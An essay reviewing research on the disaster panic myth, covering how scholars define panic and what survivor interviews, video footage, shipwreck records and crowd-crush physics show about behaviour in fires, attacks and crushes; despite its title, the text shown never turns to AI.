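# The Disaster Panic Myth: How Publics Respond to Catastrophes, and What That Implies for an AI Crisis

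## What "panic" means and why the word is disputed

The disaster panic myth is the belief that people in sudden danger lose their self-control and flee selfishly, and that their fear spreads until a whole crowd or city does the same. Disaster films rely on it. In *Panic*, the sociologist Clarke (2002) took *Independence Day* and *Armageddon* as typical examples, in which people climb over friends, family and strangers to get away. Officials often share the belief, and some have kept bad news from the public because of it.

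Since the early 1950s, social scientists have gone into towns after earthquakes, tornadoes, floods and explosions to study how people behaved, and their findings look little like disaster films. Most people stay where they are, sometimes for too long. Those who leave tend to go with their families, many stop to help strangers, and wild flight is rarely found. Researchers in this tradition call the popular belief in panic a disaster myth. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) defines a disaster myth as a scientifically refuted belief about how people behave in disasters, and cites a count of about 70, including the belief that looting is common. Calling the belief in panic a myth therefore implies that research has already refuted it, but whether it has depends a good deal on what "panic" means.

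### What counts as panic

Much of the argument goes back to E. L. Quarantelli, co-founder of the Disaster Research Center. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) found two ideas behind the many uses of the word. One is extreme, groundless fear, named after the Greek god Pan, who could cause terror where there was no threat. The other is flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, as in his example of parents who abandon their young children to save themselves. His own 1954 definition, as given by Ma, Wang and Larrañaga (2011), includes elements of both. It describes panic as an acute fear reaction with loss of self-control, followed by "non-social and non-rational flight".

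In this sense, a person panics when they feel acute fear, flee, drop ordinary social ties, and stop weighing the consequences. The term "mass panic" adds the claim that this behaviour spreads through a crowd or a population. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, records that by 1975 Quarantelli had described panic as non-social but not antisocial, meaning that people who panic disregard others but do not set out to hurt them.

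A man who runs from a burning theatre and leaves his coat has not panicked. He may be terrified, but he has abandoned nobody, and the coat is worth less than the seconds it would take to fetch. Even if he leaves his small daughter in the next seat, which is close to Quarantelli's own example, the definition counts this as panic only if he has stopped weighing the consequences, and neither a bystander nor camera footage could establish that. He may have run blindly, thought that her mother had her by the hand, or judged that he could not get her out alive. Only the first of these meets every part of the definition.

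Survivors use the word much more freely. Clarke read the testimony of passengers from an American Airlines jet that slid off a runway in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1999 and burst into flames. One man said that after the plane stopped "panic set in". He then described working with several others to widen a hole in the fuselage, and letting a flight attendant and six to eight people out ahead of him. Clarke thinks survivors who talk this way are usually reporting fear.

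People who run from danger are not necessarily panicking. Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), in *Images of Disaster Behavior*, distinguish panic from ordinary flight, in which people keep acting as parents, neighbours or friends as they leave. When a flood threatened the Denver area in 1965, 92 percent of family members left together. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, adds that rushing for the exits of a burning building may be the only rational thing to do. He considers the label arbitrary because observers usually apply it afterwards, especially if many people died.

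Quarantelli also ties panic to a particular situation, in which people run because they believe they can still escape. Those who see no way out, such as a crew in a sunken submarine or miners behind a collapse, do not panic in this sense, however frightened they are. Quarantelli and Dynes set stricter conditions, which few disasters meet in full: a confined space, exits that may close, a very sudden threat to life, and people nearby who have already abandoned the person in danger.

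Outside disaster research, "panic" has several other meanings. Aguirre distinguishes five uses of the word. He roughly guesses that the psychiatric panic attack and "mass hysteria" (physical symptoms that spread through a group without a medical cause) together make up 75 to 80 percent of the research literature, and that panic flight makes up 5 percent or less. In a moral panic, part of the public demands protection from a category of people it sees as dangerous, often because of unfounded claims, and no one has to flee. "Panic buying" is a looser term still. *Is it really "panic buying"?*, a 2022 study of shopping early in the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that people apply the word ad hoc and that it does not predict or explain what shoppers do.

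### Where the idea came from

The idea of the panicking crowd is older than the systematic study of disasters. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer hostile to democracy and the labour movement, argued in *The Crowd* (1895) that people in a crowd lose their individual judgement, take up whatever others suggest and catch emotions from one another. Aguirre notes that Le Bon never discussed panic flight as such, but later writers did. The psychologist William McDougall wrote in 1920 that sudden danger could turn any gathering into a crowd whose members felt an irresistible instinct to flee. Robert Park and Ernest Burgess called panic "the crowd in dissolution" in an early American sociology textbook. Quarantelli notes that these early accounts typically took their examples from journalism and popular books.

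In 1938 an American radio network broadcast Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* in the form of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Two years later the psychologist Hadley Cantril published a book on the reaction, with "the Psychology of Panic" in its subtitle, that seemed to supply proof of public panic. Critics later found that its scenes of wild flight came from newspapers of the time, although readers could easily mistake them for results of Cantril's survey. The share of listeners who took the play for news is also uncertain, with Quarantelli giving 12 percent and Mawson 28 percent. According to Mawson, most of the frightened believers contacted relatives and friends rather than fleeing.

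Bombing in the Second World War did not cause the citywide panic that many planners of the 1930s had expected. According to Clarke, researchers for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German and Japanese cities after air attack, found little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. Aguirre takes from the same survey that most German civilians kept working and taking part in community life through the raids of 1944 and 1945. Mawson notes that the authorities in England faced reluctance to leave rather than flight, as many parents kept their children at home in the cities when the government wanted to send them to the countryside. Much of this evidence comes from surveys of survivors after the war, so it is better evidence of how people behaved over months of bombing than of how they behaved in the minutes inside a raid.

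Nuclear weapons revived the worry about mass panic. Quarantelli and Dynes trace the first coherent programme of disaster research to US government agencies that had to plan for the new weapons. With government support, the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago ran a project on natural disasters from 1950 to 1954, and in 1952 the National Academy of Sciences appointed a Committee on Disaster Studies. Researchers who looked for panic had trouble finding it. In 1971, after twenty years in the field, Quarantelli could name only a handful of clear cases outside the military in which more than three or four dozen people had panicked. Some thirty years later, when he and his colleagues had done nearly 700 field studies, he wrote to Clarke that he could cite only a very few marginal instances and that social scientists should stop using panic as a concept.

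Many of the physicists and engineers who simulate crowds kept using the word "panic". In 2000 Dirk Helbing, Illés Farkas and Tamás Vicsek published a model of "escape panic" in *Nature*, and nearly 3,000 papers have since cited it. Haghani and Ronchi (2023) checked its references in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* and found that it cited an article called "The myth of panic" to support the statement that panic sometimes breaks out in fires. Aguirre searched a publications database in 2021 for work on computer simulation of building evacuations, and about a quarter of the 1,580 results mentioned panic. The old definition is still in use. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and panic escape*, a modelling paper from 2025, opens by describing panic as a surge of fear that overwhelms clear thinking, and links mass panic to herd behaviour.

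### Is panic rare only by definition?

If panic is defined strictly enough, almost no behavior will qualify, and panic will be rare by definition. Clarke's account of the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky shows how this can happen. When smoke and flames reached the main room, some people screamed, some pushed and some jumped over tables. Clarke concludes that few of them panicked, on the grounds that they did not hit the people ahead of them with chairs or drag them aside by the hair. Under a looser definition, the pushing might count as panic.

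In *The Utility of a Panic Model on Simulating Crowd Disasters*, Ma and colleagues argue that researchers who define panic as irrationality will never find it, because even extreme conduct can be rational to the person doing it. They propose a weaker definition, disorganisation due to fear, and with it they find panic in every major crowd disaster. But they infer panic from outcomes, such as the number of deaths or lost shoes, and they hold that any crowd disaster involves some. A crush can kill people in a crowd where hardly anyone is afraid until the end, and this approach would still count it as panic.

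Whether behaviour counts as panic also depends on the observer's judgement. D. D. Smith happened to be in a room at the Tower of London when a bomb exploded there in July 1974, and he later interviewed survivors. According to Aguirre's account of the study, Smith judged that 20 of the 80 people present acted in panic and another 20 in a confused manner. This was a single room, and another sociologist might have classified the same people differently, but a quarter of those present is a substantial share.

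Aguirre would keep the concept of panic but redefine it as the spontaneous, synchronised behaviour of people who pursue new norms or relations as they respond to a real or perceived threat with little time to act. Under this definition, panic flight can be rational and can follow social norms. He objects to Quarantelli's portrayal of people who flee in panic as self-centred, because most studies of evacuations show people deeply concerned for one another.

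I think the disagreement is partly verbal.

Quarantelli could accept all of those studies and still reply that the evacuees in them did not panic. Evidence that most fleeing people look after each other cannot refute his definition; it can only show how rarely the definition applies. Aguirre's wording is also a problem, because it seems to cover the unplanned boat evacuation of Manhattan on 11 September 2001, yet he cites that evacuation as a case without competitive panic flight, which uses "panic" in the narrow sense again.

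A better approach is to ask separately whether people ran, pushed, left their companions behind or went back for them. The answers don't depend on how panic is defined, and much of the field evidence comes in this form. But Clarke concedes that nobody has made a full survey of disasters, so there are no statistics showing that panic is rare, and the claim rests on the accumulated experience of people who have studied many disasters.

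### Rarity, expectation and harm

Writers on the panic myth often treat several claims as one, though they need different evidence. One is that panic is rare, and the evidence for or against it includes interviews, footage, casualty records and experiments. Another is that officials expect panic, which surveys and official papers can test. Belief in disaster myths varies by country and by myth. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues cite British research in which police officers and event stewards held these myths about as often as the general public, or slightly less. They also cite Japanese research in which belief in disaster crime was widespread and belief in panic was less common.

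Quarantelli and Dynes described in 1971 how acting on the expectation of panic can cause harm. Officials who think that people cannot handle a threat rationally hold back the warning until the last minute, which leaves the public less time to get away. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/Nuclear Incident*, a paper on how to plan for such emergencies, adds that silence may itself create the disorder officials hoped to prevent. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess included officials' fear of a panicking public in what they called elite panic.

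This claim does not depend on panic being rare. Even if people might panic in a room with one closing exit, an early warning could still save most of them. Clarke believes that more people would have escaped the Kentucky fire if they had felt the urgency sooner. However, direct tests of the claim are scarce. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues found 21 publications on how disaster myths affect first responders' decisions, 14 of which dealt with panic. Only one compared the strategies preferred by people who believed the myths and people who did not, and none tested whether responders without the belief act differently in a real emergency.

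## Interviews and inquiries after fires, attacks and crushes

Most of the evidence on who ran, who pushed and who went back for a companion comes from asking the people who were there. The National Opinion Research Center's studies of the early 1950s dealt with natural disasters. *Everyone for themselves?* (Drury, Cocking and Reicher, 2009) traces the scholarly criticism of "mass panic" to Quarantelli (1954) and Fritz and Williams (1957), who described mutual aid, orderliness and courtesy as more typical of disasters than competition between individuals. But a tornado hits a whole town and rarely leaves people struggling for one door. Burning rooms and crowds under attack come closer to the conditions that Quarantelli and Dynes set for panic, so the later studies of these events are a harder test of whether people cooperate.

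### A nightclub fire and a concert crush

On Memorial Day weekend in 1977, about 1,200 people were in the Cabaret Room of the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky. The room had two side exits that led outdoors and a front exit that led into the rest of the club, where a fire had started. According to Corbett, in *Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire Revisited*, a young busboy took the microphone during the opening act, announced the fire and asked everyone to leave. Some left at once, but many did not. Clarke writes that a handful of people tried the front exit, met smoke and flames and came back, while the others queued calmly at the side doors until the smoke reached them. The fire killed 165 people, all of them near the two side exits, according to Clarke.

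The sociologist Norris Johnson, partly with Feinberg, studied how the 1,215 patrons of the Cabaret Room tried to get out. In Aguirre's summary, people pushed and jumped over tables where locked doors had forced them back against the flow. Even then, most evacuees stayed orderly, and help was more typical than aggression. Some patrons went back into the burning building to search for the people they had come with. Quarantelli also concludes from Johnson's work that cooperation predominated and the social order held. Neither he nor Aguirre gives a percentage, so the fire is good evidence of how most patrons behaved but doesn't reliably show how many behaved differently.

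The records of the fire are unusually rich. The Kentucky State Police took statements from staff and others who had been at the club. Maps of the routes people took also survive, and at least one shows somebody going back inside. Young (2024), in *Where the Smoke Was Coming From*, turned this archive into a dataset and used it to build a computer model of the evacuation. Police officers want to know how a fire started and who was responsible, and they have no theory of crowds to defend, so their files are a useful check on sociologists' work. However, witnesses may also be more guarded with the police.

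Johnson's other case was a crush in December 1979 outside the Riverfront Coliseum in Cincinnati, where eleven people died before a concert by The Who. About 8,000 people were waiting. After the doors opened, about 25 of them fell, and Clarke reports that people nearby formed a human cordon to protect them, which gave way under the push from behind. Johnson (1987), in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, analysed transcripts of interviews with concertgoers and with police who had been on duty, and concluded that panic did not cause the deaths. The police interviews strengthen this conclusion because officers had less reason than fans to protect the fans' reputation. The people at the back were trying to get in, had nothing to flee from, and did not know that anyone had fallen. This was hardly panic flight in any strict sense, though the public generally took it for that.

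*Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order* (Johnson, 1987) argues that people in danger may turn on one another once they come to believe that ordinary civility no longer applies and that competing for oneself is legitimate. Johnson called this "unregulated competition". To a bystander it could look just like the panic of disaster films, but the cause is different. These people are acting on a judgment about their situation, perhaps a correct one, and have not lost the ability to think.

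### Attacks in New York, London and Paris

Almost everyone below the impact floors of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 survived. Clarke credits much of this to people staying calm. Aguirre describes a study by Connell of survivors' first-person accounts in newspapers, which found that people on the stairs had worked out rules as they went. They moved in single file, did not talk or cut in, and passed information and supplies up and down the line. Some survivors told of people being trampled, which Clarke treats as unusual. He also cites a man who watched from the north side of the complex and estimated that 95 percent of those around him were completely calm. Newspapers choose whose stories they print, and the 95 percent figure is one bystander's guess, so neither source shows how common panic was.

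Safety improvements, as well as calm, help explain the survivors' escape. *Far from the madding crowd*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine SHP Online, reports that people took two and a half hours on average to leave after a car bomb exploded in the basement in 1993. The towers then got photoluminescent exit signs and a fire drill every six months. In 2001 the North Tower stood for an hour and 42 minutes after the impact. At the 1993 pace, many of the survivors would still have been on the stairs when it fell, however calm they were.

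On 7 July 2005, three bombs exploded on the London Underground and one on a bus. They killed 56 people, including the bombers, and injured more than 700, according to *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a review of official guidance. Most of the commuters were among strangers, and many survivors spent some time underground with no contact with the emergency services. In *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, and found that selfish behaviour was rare and mutual help more common. Strangers shared water, tied tourniquets and lifted the injured. The researchers link this help to a sense of unity that at least some survivors felt because of the danger.

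Only part of the London material came from the researchers' own interviews, and the rest was secondary. Dezecache, Martin and colleagues, whose own study appears below, point out that researchers who rely on media accounts can't control what survivors were asked. The situation also differed from a fire with a closing exit. Survivors believed they were still in danger of death, but the bombs had already gone off, and passengers would have gained little by pushing past each other. The London accounts are therefore stronger evidence that strangers help each other after a blast than that they don't compete for a way out.

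Dezecache, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Nature and determinants of social actions during a mass shooting*, give the most detailed count of supportive and unsupportive actions. On 13 November 2015, three gunmen attacked an audience of about 1,500 at the Bataclan, a Paris concert hall, and killed 90 people. Between June and November 2016, the team interviewed 32 survivors for an average of an hour and three-quarters each. They identified 426 episodes in which one person's action affected another, and classed 290 as supportive and 121 as unsupportive, leaving 15 in neither group.

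| Type of action | Episodes | Survivors reporting it (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical support, such as treating wounds or giving a leg-up | 129 | 29 |
| Information about exits, gunmen or police | 74 | 29 |
| Emotional support, such as holding hands | 72 | 28 |
| Ad hoc rules, such as priority for some people | 15 | 11 |
| Force at others' expense | 69 | 28 |
| Neglect of others' welfare | 29 | 17 |
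| Commands given regardless of others' welfare | 23 | 16 |

All 32 survivors had seen or taken part in something supportive, and all but one also described something unsupportive. Several people told others to run while a gunman was reloading. People hiding in one room voted on who should speak to the police. Others refused to let newcomers into their shelter. The same person could be supportive at one moment and unsupportive at another, and the gunmen's movements changed what people could do from one minute to the next.

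The 69 episodes of force cannot all be counted as panic flight, because the category covers trampling and pushing whether or not the person meant it. One of the paper's examples is a survivor who "got stepped on a little bit" when the crowd moved. Another is a man who pounded on a door and threatened to kill the people behind it if they did not open it, but he had a ten-year-old child with him, so he had hardly abandoned his social ties. The case closest to the strict definition is a survivor who let go of their husband's hand, stepped on bodies and did not look back, and who put this down to instinct and called it "hyper selfish". This may have been panic in the full sense, but an interviewer months later could not establish whether the survivor had stopped weighing the consequences, and stopping to check on people on the floor while the gunmen were still there might have got the couple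 killed.

Dezecache and colleagues also modeled when reported acts were more likely to be supportive. Across all the episodes, the odds of support were about 40 percent lower when people could reach an exit than when they could not, and about a third lower when they were under fire. For the survivors' own acts, the odds were about two-thirds lower when escape was possible. The estimates are rough, with standard errors around half the size of some effects, and support remained common in every condition. But the lower odds when people could get out fit Quarantelli's view that panic flight needs some hope of escape. People who cannot leave have little to gain by competing, and they have more time to look after each other.

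Not all of the help was selfless. The survivors had themselves taken part in 123 of the supportive episodes. The researchers judged that 65 of these were altruistic, 50 benefited both sides and 8 benefited only the survivor. Some people comforted a crying stranger so that the gunmen would not hear.

### Why survivors say "panic"

Survivors often say there was panic even when they go on to describe something else. Clarke quotes a construction worker from the 34th floor of the North Tower who reached the stairwell and found "a mass panic" there, though nearly everyone on the lower floors got out. After the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people, survivors claimed that they had not panicked but that those around them had, according to Aguirre. Most of these accounts must be partly wrong if most of the people there gave them.

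For *Everyone for themselves?*, Drury and colleagues interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including the sinking of the cruise ship Jupiter in 1988 and the fatal crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in 1989. Eleven survivors spoke of mass panic, but some of them had also described order and calm. When the interviewer asked them about this, some denied that there had been mass panic. Others said that only one or two people had panicked, or that people had been afraid, even screaming, without losing control.

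Witnesses speak of panic because they can hear screams and see people run but cannot see what others are thinking, and in ordinary English "panic" covers the screaming, the running and the state of mind. Interviewers also supply the word, as Drury and colleagues did when they asked whether anyone had panicked. People can also use it to assign blame. Clarke's example is the 2001 disaster at a football stadium in Ghana, in which well over 100 people died. He argues that calling it a panic draws attention away from the police who fired tear gas into the crowd and from the locked exits.

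This reading can be pushed too far, because if a researcher counts every report of calm as an observation and every report of panic as loose talk, no testimony could count against the claim that panic is rare. Only 7 of the 21 survivors described "order and calm", while 11 spoke of mass panic. The interviews are less ambiguous about what the survivors saw people do. Seventeen of the 21 had seen survivors help others, and 8 had seen survivors act selfishly. In total, they described 48 people helping and 9 acting selfishly.

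### What interviews miss

Interviews with survivors may underreport selfish behaviour, because people who were pushed aside or left behind are less likely to have lived to describe it, and people who got out by pushing may not volunteer for an interview. At the Bataclan, 90 of about 1,500 people died, and the 32 interviewees were some 2 percent of those present. They came forward through two victims' associations, and more than four in five had a university education. Most of the 21 survivors had answered newspaper advertisements or been suggested by earlier interviewees. BPS Research Digest's *Emergencies inspire crowd cooperation, not panic* (2009) reports the researchers' caution that survivors less willing to talk might have told a different story.

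One piece of evidence about the people who died comes from the Station fire. Rhode Island's chief medical officer told Aguirre that the bodies showed no marks of blows or other violence. One would expect such marks if people had fought their way to the exits. The evidence covers a single fire and comes from personal correspondence. People can also be shoved or abandoned without being bruised, so it is stronger evidence against fighting at the exits than against other selfish behavior.

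Memory is a further difficulty. One of the 21 survivors was recalling a hotel fire from 1971, more than thirty years before the study appeared. The Bataclan interviews took place within about a year of the attack, but most of the interviewees scored above the detection threshold on a questionnaire for post-traumatic stress. Survivors also rehearse their stories. *Collective memories and social roles* analysed testimony from 112 survivors of the November 2015 attacks in Paris, 79 of whom had been in the Bataclan. Most had already given accounts to police, journalists, charities or lawyers, and their testimony followed a common template in which the speaker was first a spectator, then a victim and then a survivor. *Remembering 7/7*, by Brown, Allen and Reavey, describes a "collective shaping" of personal memories of the London bombings. If the public story is that strangers pulled together,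 survivors may come to remember more of the moments that fit it.

Survivors may also be ashamed to admit selfishness. Of the 21 survivors, 11 said that they had helped somebody and one admitted to having been selfish. Drury and colleagues answer this objection partly by asking about other people's conduct, and partly by pointing to everyday orderliness such as queuing, which carries less moral weight than heroism. The first answer is better, though not complete, because survivors may want to protect the reputation of their crowd as well as their own. The second is weakened by the figures for "order and calm". The most useful reports may be those from people who received help, since needing a stranger's help brings them little credit. Twelve of the 21 survivors said that others had helped them. Some survivors also admit to conduct that others might hide. One survivor of the Bataclan attack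 told interviewers about ignoring a woman who had fallen after a bullet hit her.

The 11 emergencies vary in how well they test people's behaviour when they fear death. They include evacuations of office towers in London and Frankfurt for attacks that never came, and a free concert on Brighton beach in 2002 where 250,000 people turned up and nobody died. One of the most vivid accounts of selfishness came from a woman at that concert who had not felt threatened by the rising tide. She said that people barged past her without courtesy, and that "the others were the enemy". She was describing a bad-tempered crowd, so her story is not evidence of how people behave when they fear for their lives.

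Researchers then have to decide what to count. CTIF's *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*, from an international fire-service body, gives Johnson's definition of panic, which is based on selfish competition, alongside another that covers terror, confusion and irrational behaviour. Anyone using the second definition would have found more panic at Beverly Hills than Johnson did, and Smith's count at the Tower of London depended on a similar choice. The researchers also checked whether others could apply their categories. In *Everyone for themselves?*, a second coder agreed with the first on 152 of 189 items. In the Bataclan study, outside judges agreed almost perfectly with the researchers on which acts were supportive, but a little less well on the finer types of support. This agreement rules out careless coding, but it does not show that the categories are the right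 ones. None of the categories measures panic flight in the strict sense.

The evidence for help between strangers withstands these objections best. People who gave help, received it or watched it describe it in several countries and in different kinds of emergency. The evidence that some people push, trample or turn others away is almost as strong, because nearly every Bataclan survivor described something of the kind and had little reason to invent it. The interviews cannot show how common one is relative to the other, because people recall some acts more readily than others. Dezecache and colleagues acknowledge this about their own figures, and it applies equally to the 48 and 9 in the smaller study. Interviews also cannot show whether one person in a hundred or one in ten thousand flees in panic.

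### Delay in leaving

The findings on delay are more reliable. Survivors have no obvious motive to invent a story about hearing a warning and staying put, and casualty records, which don't depend on how people remember their own courage, support the findings. At the Beverly Hills club, Feinberg and Johnson found that the larger the group people had come with, the more likely its members were to die, with a correlation of 0.791 (1 would be a perfect match). Aguirre and colleagues found the same pattern at the Station nightclub, where people who had come alone had the lowest death rate.

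Aguirre thinks members of larger groups probably put off leaving while they looked for one another, and so reached the exits after everyone else. Researchers have not agreed on this, and Benjamin Cornwell has suggested that the way a group divides internally matters, rather than its size. Either way, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a crowd in which people looked out only for themselves. After the 1993 bomb at the World Trade Center, work groups whose members knew and cared for each other took the longest to start down the stairs. Loyalty makes panic flight rare, but the delay it causes can kill people when a room is filling with smoke.

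Late warnings add to the delay. *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters* reviews the official inquiries into the Hillsborough crush and five fires, including those at Beverly Hills and London's King's Cross station. It finds a pattern of delay in warning the public and relates it to misconceptions about panic. An inquiry can question managers and staff as well as survivors, so it is a better source than interviews on when a warning went out. The reason for a late warning is harder to establish, since a manager may hesitate out of doubt about the danger as easily as out of fear of a stampede. At Beverly Hills, the busboy's announcement to a packed room did not cause a rush for the doors, and many who heard it did not leave at once.

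## Video footage, survival records and crowd crushes

Video of an emergency records what people did, whether or not they remember it or would admit to it. In September 2017 a mobile phone charger overheated and exploded on a London Underground train at Tower Hill, causing a small fire. Philpot and Levine (2022), in *Evacuation Behavior in a Subway Train Emergency*, used video to identify the first action of each of the 40 passengers in the carriage. According to a University of Sussex briefing on crowd flight, the most common were running (about a fifth), walking (19 percent), picking up something that was not within reach (16 percent), staying to watch (14 percent) and letting other people through (14 percent). Almost everyone then queued patiently to get out. Most left by the exit farthest from the explosion, whether or not it was their nearest, and some later checked on others or asked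 about fire extinguishers.

These 40 people could all get away from a small fire, so they had much less reason to push than the patrons of a nightclub filling with smoke. Au-Yeung, Philpot and colleagues studied CCTV footage of a more dangerous event, a 2015 knife attack at Leytonstone station, in *Spontaneous public response to a marauding knife attack on the London underground*. People left quickly as the threat grew, but at every phase some members of the public stepped in, and they coordinated with each other. Philpot and Levine report similar behavior in footage of street violence in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, where bystanders intervened in more than 90 percent of aggressive incidents, usually three or four of them together. A few people can hold off a man with a knife or break up a fight, but they would find it much harder to stop a gunman.

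Bernardini and Quagliarini's 2021 study, summarised in the Sussex briefing, comes closest to measuring how often people help or push during attacks. They coded 39 videos of eight incidents in Europe, most of them vehicle attacks, shootings or explosions. Helpful acts, such as passing on information, appeared in 58 percent of scenes, and selfish or competitive acts in 40 percent. These are shares of scenes, not people, so a scene with one person shoving counts as much as a scene with fifty. Even so, 40 percent is too high to claim that film of attacks shows only solidarity.

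### Running, filming and delay

Van der Wal, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*, collected a larger set of 126 public videos of 107 incidents, including fires, storms, shootings and alarms with no visible cause. They looked for three behaviours they considered risky. At least one person was filming instead of leaving in 56 percent of the videos, and at least one was running in 48 percent. In 35 percent, most of the people in view delayed, for example by collecting belongings or taking more than half a minute to start moving.

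The percentages are not comparable, because a video counted as showing running if even one person ran, but as showing delay only if most of the people in view delayed. Delay may therefore have been more common than running among the people filmed, despite its lower percentage. The percentage for filming is also hard to interpret, because bystanders, visitors or evacuees shot 83 percent of the videos, and places where nobody was filming would seldom have entered the sample.

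| Situation in the video | Videos with delay | Videos with running |
|---|---|---|
| Perceivable threat | 26% | 71% |
| No perceivable threat | 47% | 15% |
| Alarm sounding | 49% | 12% |
| No alarm | 28% | 65% |
| Staff guiding people out | 20% | 33% |
| No staff guidance | 42% | 55% |

People mostly ran when they could perceive a threat, though this is partly a result of the coding, which counted screaming people as a perceivable threat. Alarms were associated with more delay, probably because many sound where nobody can see any danger. When van der Wal and colleagues controlled for visible threats and other announcements, the link between alarms and delay was no longer statistically significant, but staff guidance still cut the odds of delay by about two-thirds. In TU Delft's *Safety first*, van der Wal says that when an alarm gives no concrete message, many people at first do nothing and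 look at each other, and if one person does not act, neither does the next.

The study cannot settle whether people help or push, because the researchers coded neither. They also left out crowd collapses.

### What footage misses

Philpot and Levine warn that CCTV footage is often incomplete, has no sound and gives little context. To deal with this, they draw up a fixed list of visible behaviours, which they call an ethogram, and code only those. This makes the coding more reliable, but it doesn't recover the missing information. If a man runs past a woman who has fallen, a viewer can't tell whether he saw her, or whether she is his wife or a stranger, and whether he panicked in the strict sense depends on those facts.

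Many recordings also start late. Van der Wal and colleagues could measure response times in only 78 of their 126 videos, because in the others the emergency had already begun. They add that people may not have uploaded the most distressing material. Somebody fighting for breath in a doorway is also unlikely to be holding up a phone, so bystanders' videos probably come mostly from people who had some room and time, and underrepresent the places where competition would be fiercest. Fixed cameras do not have this problem, but they and webcams supplied only 5 percent of the videos.

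### Who survives a shipwreck

Shipwreck records cover nearly everybody on board, including the dead, whom interviewers cannot reach. In 2010 the economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler used such records to compare two British liners with similar passengers. The *Titanic* took two hours and forty minutes to sink in 1912. The *Lusitania* sank in about 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in 1915. On the *Titanic*, women, children and first-class passengers were more likely than others to survive. On the *Lusitania* they had no such advantage, and young adults were the most likely to survive. The economists concluded that people who have only minutes try to save themselves, and that norms such as "women and children first" return when there is more time.

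But the records show only who lived, so the economists had to infer how people behaved. The *Lusitania* tilted so steeply that its crew could launch only a few lifeboats successfully, and many people ended up in cold water. Young adults can climb a sloping deck more easily and stay afloat longer than children or old people, so they would have survived more often even if everybody on board had behaved generously.

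In 2012 Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson examined 18 shipwrecks over three centuries and found no link between how long a ship took to sink and how strongly social norms affected who survived. Overall, women survived less often than men, and crew survived more often than passengers. The *Titanic*, which shapes most people's idea of a shipwreck, was an exception. Elinder and Erixson thought "every man for himself" best described the pattern.

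Selfishness is one explanation, but physical strength and training would produce much the same figures. Men were on average stronger, more of them could swim, and they were not hampered by long skirts. Elinder and Erixson found that the survival gap between men and women narrowed after the First World War, which fits changes in clothing and swimming as well as changes in manners. The crew knew the way to the boats and were often awake and on deck when passengers were in their cabins. Some also had places in the lifeboats because they were needed to launch and row them.

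The better evidence for selfishness is that women's survival rates were higher, relative to men's, when the captain ordered women and children to go first. An order doesn't change men's strength or swimming ability, so if it raised women's chances, some men on the other ships were probably taking places they could have given up. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a captain who gave such an order may also have run a better evacuation in other ways.

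Even if this is right, it does not show that men panicked. A man who keeps his seat in a lifeboat while a stranger drowns may be calm and weighing the consequences carefully. The shipwrecks challenge the more hopeful claim that people in danger put each other first. Much of the help that survivors of the London bombings described did not require anyone to give up their own chance of escape. Giving up a place in a lifeboat may mean dying, and people seem less willing to do it. The records also cannot show whether people who kept their own places helped others in smaller ways. According to the Sussex briefing, a case study of the *Costa Concordia*, which ran aground off Italy in 2012, suggests that pushing was brief and confined to certain pinch points, and that most of the evacuation was cooperative or neutral.

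### How a crush kills

In many of the worst fatal crushes hardly anyone could move, although newspapers often call them stampedes, which suggests that people ran and trampled each other. A crush begins when people enter a space faster than others leave it. With two or three people to the square metre, everyone can still choose where to step. At around five, people touch on all sides and tend to move when their neighbours move. The crowd engineer John Fruin estimated that at about seven a crowd behaves almost like a fluid. When somebody shifts their weight, the people next to them shift too, and the movement passes through the crowd as a wave that can lift people off their feet.

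Each person in a crowd may lean only slightly on the one in front, but someone held against a fence or a wall bears the combined force of a long row of people. When bodies press from the front and the back, the chest can't expand to breathe in, and the person loses consciousness and may die within minutes, often while still upright. Doctors call this compressive asphyxia. If somebody falls, the people who were leaning on them lose their support and fall too, and the pile grows. Those at the back see none of this and keep walking forward at an ordinary pace, each adding a little to the pressure.

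None of these steps requires fear. A dense crowd can lift people out of their shoes even when nobody has run, so the shoes left behind after a crowd disaster, one of the signs from which Ma and colleagues infer panic, are weak evidence of it.

On 15 April 1989, a large crowd of Liverpool supporters built up outside the turnstiles at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield before a football match. The police opened an exit gate to relieve the pressure. Many of those who came through took the tunnel straight ahead, which led to two fenced pens that were already full, although there was room in the pens at the sides. Nobody closed the tunnel or sent people another way. Inside the pens, fences blocked the way to the pitch, and a metal barrier gave way under the load. The crush killed 97 people. The supporters in the tunnel were going to watch football, not fleeing danger, much like the crowd outside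 the Who concert in Cincinnati. In 2016 an inquest jury found that the supporters' behaviour had not contributed to the disaster.

On 29 October 2022, Halloween crowds filled Itaewon, a nightlife district in Seoul. A narrow, sloping alley connects a main road by the underground station to a street of bars, and people entered it from both ends. Callers had been warning the police for more than three hours that somebody could be crushed when, late in the evening, people fell on the slope and others fell on top of them. The official death toll is 159. There was no fire or attack, and for most people in the alley the danger began when they could no longer move.

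People in both crowds were certainly terrified by the end, and some must have pushed or clawed to get air. By then the crowds were already dense enough to kill, and an announcement asking people to stay calm would have done little. Closing the tunnel or the alley half an hour earlier could have prevented the deaths.

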